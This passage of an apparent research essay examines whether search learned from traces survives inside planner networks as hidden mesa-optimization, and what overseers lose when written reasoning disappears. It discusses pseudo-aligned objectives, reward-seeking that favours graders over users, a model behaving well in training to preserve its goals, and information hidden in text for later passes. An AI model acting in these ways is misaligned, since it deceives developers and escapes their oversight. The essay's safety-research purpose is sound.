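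A penalty on running time has the opposite effect, because it favours heuristics worked out during training over computation at run time. The ability to store and recall intermediate results weakens the penalty and so favours search. A written trace gives a transformer both extra running time and storage, so on this argument removing the trace should favour heuristics for both reasons.

The argument applies imperfectly to trace shortening, however, because methods like Searchformer's loop penalize only written tokens. A forward pass takes the same compute whether its layers search or apply a rule of thumb, so shortening the trace favors neither as long as the search fits in the layers. Search still uses layers that could otherwise apply better heuristics, but the pressure against it becomes strong only when it no longer fits.

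Hubinger and colleagues also call a time penalty a "double-edged sword". It makes mesa-optimizers less likely, but those that do arise are more likely to be pseudo-aligned, because an objective that is quick to evaluate saves computation. A maze planner could show this on a small scale. It has to follow the corridors to score a branch by its actual path length, but needs only two sets of coordinates to score it by distance ignoring walls. Under time pressure, it might continue to compare branches but use the faster score. It would then pass a test for comparing values and still walk into the dead end in maze 1.

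### From a surviving search to an unreadable optimizer

The argument that persistence is dangerous has four steps:

1. Training on search traces teaches a network to search.
2. Removing the traces moves the search into the hidden states.
3. The search can then serve a goal that the developers did not choose.
4. Nobody can read it there.

The first step is supported by an argument about training as well as by the observation that trained models write search-like text. Hubinger and colleagues point out that gradient descent has to reach a mesa-optimizer through small changes that mostly improve performance. A search procedure may be hard to reach this way, because its parts are of little use until most of them are in place. Training on traces helps by rewarding each part separately. For instance, Maltoni and Ferrara's network learned backward chaining only when its training included written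 paths. Training on traces could therefore produce optimizers that training on answers would not.

But the first step can fail. Patel's models wrote plausible searches in which the verdicts did not follow from the checks, so there was little search to preserve. Valmeekam and colleagues' maze models did as well with another maze's trace as with the right one. Anyone using the argument first has to show that the model's written search determined its answers.

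The second step is unproven. Nobody appears to have looked for abandoned branches in a planner that has stopped writing its traces, and the best-understood network trained to internalize a written procedure, one that multiplies, seems to have replaced that procedure with a different one. If a planner did keep searching, it would probably do something like merging reachable sets. That is a borderline case under the 2019 definition, because the planner would choose only by whether a set contains the goal.

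Search that a network doesn't write out can sometimes still be read from its activations. Jenner and colleagues decoded the destination of a later move from a chess network that writes out no search steps. But they knew what to look for, since chess moves end on one of 64 squares. A search over compressed descriptions or constraints would be much harder to recognize.

### Whose goal would the search serve?

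Most of the danger lies in the third step, which A* training supports least. NicholasKees and janus note that the target in A* is a coordinate that the user supplies and the algorithm uses to steer, and they call such a search retargetable. A planner that can solve mazes with the goal in any position has to read the goal from each prompt, so a surviving search would look for a route to whatever square is given in the prompt.

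A planner like this might strictly meet the definition of a mesa-optimizer, which does not restrict where the objective comes from. But its mesa-objective would match the base objective, and a user could redirect it by changing two numbers. The worrying case is a network whose objective stays the same when the prompt specifies a different one.

One part of the planner's objective, the preference for shorter routes, is stored in the weights rather than given in the prompt, so training could distort it. For example, Gandhi and colleagues' reward combined correctness with the length of the search. When some plans are better than others, such a reward might teach a network to settle for whichever plan is quickest to find. Searchformer's loop guards against this by keeping only traces that end in an optimal plan.

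Researchers could test for an objective that the prompt does not supply by training a planner on mazes whose named goal is always the top right corner, then naming a different square as the goal. Different results would leave different explanations open.

| Result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| The planner ignores the named square and goes to the corner | A habit of moving up and to the right |
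| When new walls block the usual way, it finds another route to the corner | A path traced back from the corner, with no alternatives compared |
| Overwriting the hidden state that represents the corner sends it to a third square instead | The target is explicit, but the planner may still reach it without search |
| Editing the cost of a rejected route to the corner also changes its choice | Very little, if the same planner gives all four results |

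The first two results concern only the behavioural objective. The third tests whether the planner keeps its target separate from its knowledge of the maze, a separation that NicholasKees and janus suggest as a starting point for finding search. The fourth is the test of values described earlier. Together, the four results would be good evidence of a learned mesa-objective, though a harmless one that applied only to mazes.

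Training behaviour alone cannot provide this evidence. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an environment where a lamp turns on only when a button is pressed, always ten seconds later. If the reward depends on the lamp, a network that maximizes light and one that maximizes button presses will behave identically throughout training. The timing of the reward shows which event earned it, but selecting networks by their output does not use that information.

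### If the search is gone

Collapse seems to remove the risk of hidden mesa-optimization, because a network that maps a maze directly to a route neither generates nor compares alternatives. It is therefore not a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense and has no mesa-objective that could be misaligned. Hudson (2024), in *Searching for searching for search*, adds that conclusively proving a network does not search would be useful because it would imply limited generalization, which could make deception less likely.

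The conclusion about mesa-optimizers follows from the definition, but it does not show that the network is safe. A network that uses a direct heuristic can still pursue the wrong goal competently. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 environments unlike those in training. They found that salient features drove the agents' generalization, a result that does not depend on whether the agents searched. An agent that has learned to approach a conspicuous object can look goal-directed in a new environment without planning.

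Still, collapse would remove part of the danger, because a wrong goal is worse in an agent that can search for ways to reach it. If someone blocks the usual route to the red object, an agent with only a habit of approaching red things may get stuck, while one that searches can find another way. A mesa-optimizer computes its actions from its objective, so Hubinger and colleagues expect it to keep pursuing that objective in unfamiliar situations more reliably than an agent that runs on habits.

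A second reply is that a network that can either answer directly or write out its reasoning first, such as Dualformer, may lose its search when it answers directly but keep it when it writes. Even if its direct answers were shown to come from heuristics, we could not infer from this what it does when it writes out its reasoning.

Search can also reappear across several forward passes. *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* (Millidge, 2022) distinguishes mesa-optimizers within one forward pass from those that form across several. One pass could propose a plan, a later one could score it, and a third could choose, even if each pass used only heuristics. Millidge adds that a model could hide information for later passes in the wording of ordinary text, although training to predict text probably makes that hard to learn. A commenter on Hudson's post notes that language models can already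 carry out this process openly when prompted, by listing ten options, rating them and picking the best.

An agent with memory may not need text to plan. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from each moment to the next, to find food in a simulated world called ForageWorld. The training method had no planning built in, but the agents developed structured exploration, a memory of food patches and what the researchers call implicit future planning, which became apparent only when they used methods borrowed from neuroscience. Testing a single forward pass would therefore be the wrong way to rule out planning in an agent of this kind, although the study does not establish that the agents compared candidate plans.

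### Should the test be search at all?

Hubinger and colleagues are ultimately worried about systems that optimize for a coherent but unsafe goal. Their criterion is search, which they assume gives a system enough structure to expect such a goal, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

Millidge divides systems by when the optimization happens. A direct optimizer works out the best response after seeing the problem, as a chess program does when it explores a tree of moves. An amortized optimizer has learned a mapping from problems to solutions and simply applies it. In notation adapted to planning, with x for the problem and p for a plan, the two do the following:

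direct: find the plan p with the lowest cost C(p, x)
amortized: use the plan f(x), where training chose f for its low average error on other problems

Millidge argues that direct and amortized optimizers need different safety work. Given enough computing power, a direct optimizer can do things unlike anything it has done before, so its safety depends almost entirely on its objective. An amortized optimizer should mostly stay close to the solutions in its training data, so the data provides a second means of control, and sudden jumps in ability are less likely. Millidge thinks powerful mesa-optimizers are hard to fit into a forward pass of fixed length, but is quite uncertain about this and expects advanced AI to combine both kinds of optimization.

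Some commenters on the post think this is too reassuring. One objects that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that feed-forward networks can compute a wide enough range of functions that a direct optimizer might be among them. Another says that learning a distribution does not make a system benign, because any problem can be described as learning a distribution. A third points out that developers can use extra computing power to generate more training data. If the data include the unwanted solutions a direct optimizer would find, the amortized system will learn to produce them.

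The third objection applies directly to models trained on search. Searchformer's solution-only comparison models learned from plans that A* found, and Leela's network learned from the results of a tree search. If the search that generated the data had aimed at the wrong objective, these networks could have reproduced its choices without searching themselves. The wrong objective would then still shape their behavior even though search had collapsed.

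Trace-trained planners also fit neither category well. Searchformer produces each token with a learned mapping, but the tokens together carry out a direct optimization. The planners' safety properties do not match either category neatly. An ideal A* solves a maze with few walls as reliably as one with many, yet the version of Dualformer that wrote out its search solved none of the emptier mazes. A learned search can be no more general than its learned steps, so even if search survived in the hidden states, it would not necessarily have the generality that makes ideal direct optimizers worrying.

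Hudson argues that no definition of search is both complete and usable. Binary search starts with every option and discards half at each step, while gradient descent keeps changing a single option. A definition that covers both, as well as searches over outcomes or intermediate points, is so broad that Hudson calls it "useless" for identifying search in a network. The boundary of search is also unclear, since one could describe a thermostat either as following a rule or as searching over the options "up" and "down".

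Hudson also doubts that finding a search would reveal a goal. A network might compare options in pairs without scoring them. It could rank route 1 above route 2, route 2 above route 3, and route 3 above route 1. Its final choice would then depend on the order of the comparisons, and no objective function would describe its preferences. Such a network would generate, compare and reject alternatives but have no mesa-objective under the 2019 definition.

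Hudson suggests looking for substeps of search, such as generating, evaluating, comparing or eliminating options, and tracing how they combine during training. The most useful experiments on planners would do something similar, since probing for a rejected branch tests whether the network generated it, and editing the branch's value tests whether the network evaluates it. But finding only one substep proves little. NicholasKees and janus observe that an image classifier narrows a huge range of possible images down to one label, layer by layer, and few people would call that the dangerous kind of optimization.

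Knowing whether a system searches therefore helps in judging whether it could find new ways to reach a goal when circumstances change. It is a poor test of whether the system pursues a wrong goal, because agents without search can do that too, and a search could in principle serve no stable goal.

### From small planners to language models

Nearly all the detailed evidence about hidden search comes from small networks trained on one kind of puzzle. Some of it should carry over to large language models, because they also have a fixed number of layers, and in Xu and colleagues' tests larger models could plan only a few more steps without writing them out. Large models reason at far greater length in text, so a search spread over many tokens is a more pressing concern for them than one hidden in a single pass.

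The small planners do not reproduce the way a language model might acquire a goal. A maze planner learns a single task and gets its target from the prompt. Developers train a language model by reinforcement learning on many tasks, which may have nothing in common except that something grades the result. A model could learn to do each task as intended, or it could learn to seek reward, which means working out what the grader will score highly and doing that. Reward-seeking would be much closer to an objective of the model's own, because it would stay the same from prompt to prompt.

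Researchers have begun to model when this might happen. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

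Variety in training environments could favour general strategies. If training spreads T updates evenly over N environments, a skill that helps in only one of them has about T/N chances to grow stronger, while a strategy that helps in all of them has T. The same division by N appears in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, where it favours search. *Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model of reward-seeking, finds that enough variety can compensate for a low starting probability. The boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

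Experiments on large models have produced conflicting results so far. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of the model o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, taught each that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another, and found that later versions favored the grader's preference more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell whether the variety of their training explains the conflicting results, but the failure to replicate is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking.

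Even a clear case of reward-seeking would not show whether a model searches, because the experiments measure whom a model sides with, and a model could favour its grader out of habit. Results from small networks suggest that varied training can favour a general procedure without favouring search as usually pictured. Kim, He and colleagues got reliable path-finding only after they balanced the difficulty of their training graphs, and the networks then learned to merge sets. A dangerous hidden mesa-optimizer needs both a procedure that works in many situations and an objective that persists across them. The theory gives reasons to expect varied training to favour each, but no experiment has yet found the two together in the hidden states of a language model.

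### What overseers lose with the text

Written reasoning sometimes reveals things nobody was looking for. While reviewing transcripts from standard tests of the language model GLM-5.3, Højmark and Newman (2026) noticed it reasoning about its own training (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). For instance, it sometimes considered that a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely later. The tests did not mention training, and the researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning.

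In their examples, the model appeared to believe that its developers intended the goals it was protecting. But a model with bad goals could reason the same way, behave well during training so that its goals survived, and pursue them afterwards. If GLM-5.3 had done this reasoning in continuous thoughts, the reviewers could not have noticed it by reading. They could have trained a probe to detect it, but only if someone had already thought of the possibility and collected labelled examples.

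*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* makes the general point that when models reason in hidden states, people lose the main record they can monitor. It recommends treating the models' thoughts as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". Decoding a few words from a continuous thought does not restore that record, because the decoded words may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

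Search traces are also useful for oversight because they contain the options a model rejected, while the final plan shows only what it chose. A trace might show that the model considered a harmful plan and dropped it because it required too many resources, which would be important to know even if the final plan were harmless. Hidden states may not preserve this information for long if the reasons for rejecting a branch fade like the early values in Liang and Pan's arithmetic chains. Overseers might then have to detect the rejected plan in the layers where the network considers it, if it appears there at all.

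Losing the written trace matters less where it was already an unreliable account of how the model reached its answer. After reinforcement learning, for example, most of the correct plans from Valmeekam and colleagues' maze model came with invalid traces. An overseer who trusted those traces would often have misunderstood how the model found its route, so removing them would remove some false reassurance as well as useful information.

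Limits on silent planning give some protection for now. A model that can plan only a few steps within its layers has to write text to plan further, and an overseer can at least examine that text. Stepwise internalization weakens this protection by training the model to do more steps within its layers. Continuous thoughts weaken it more directly by giving the model extra forward passes that produce no text.

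Keeping a written mode for audits does not fully solve the problem. If a developer deployed a model in its fast direct mode but audited it in the written mode, the audit would cover a different computation from the one users rely on. Even if both modes gave the same answer, a readable search in the written mode would not show that the direct mode had also searched, or that it had reached the answer for the same reasons.
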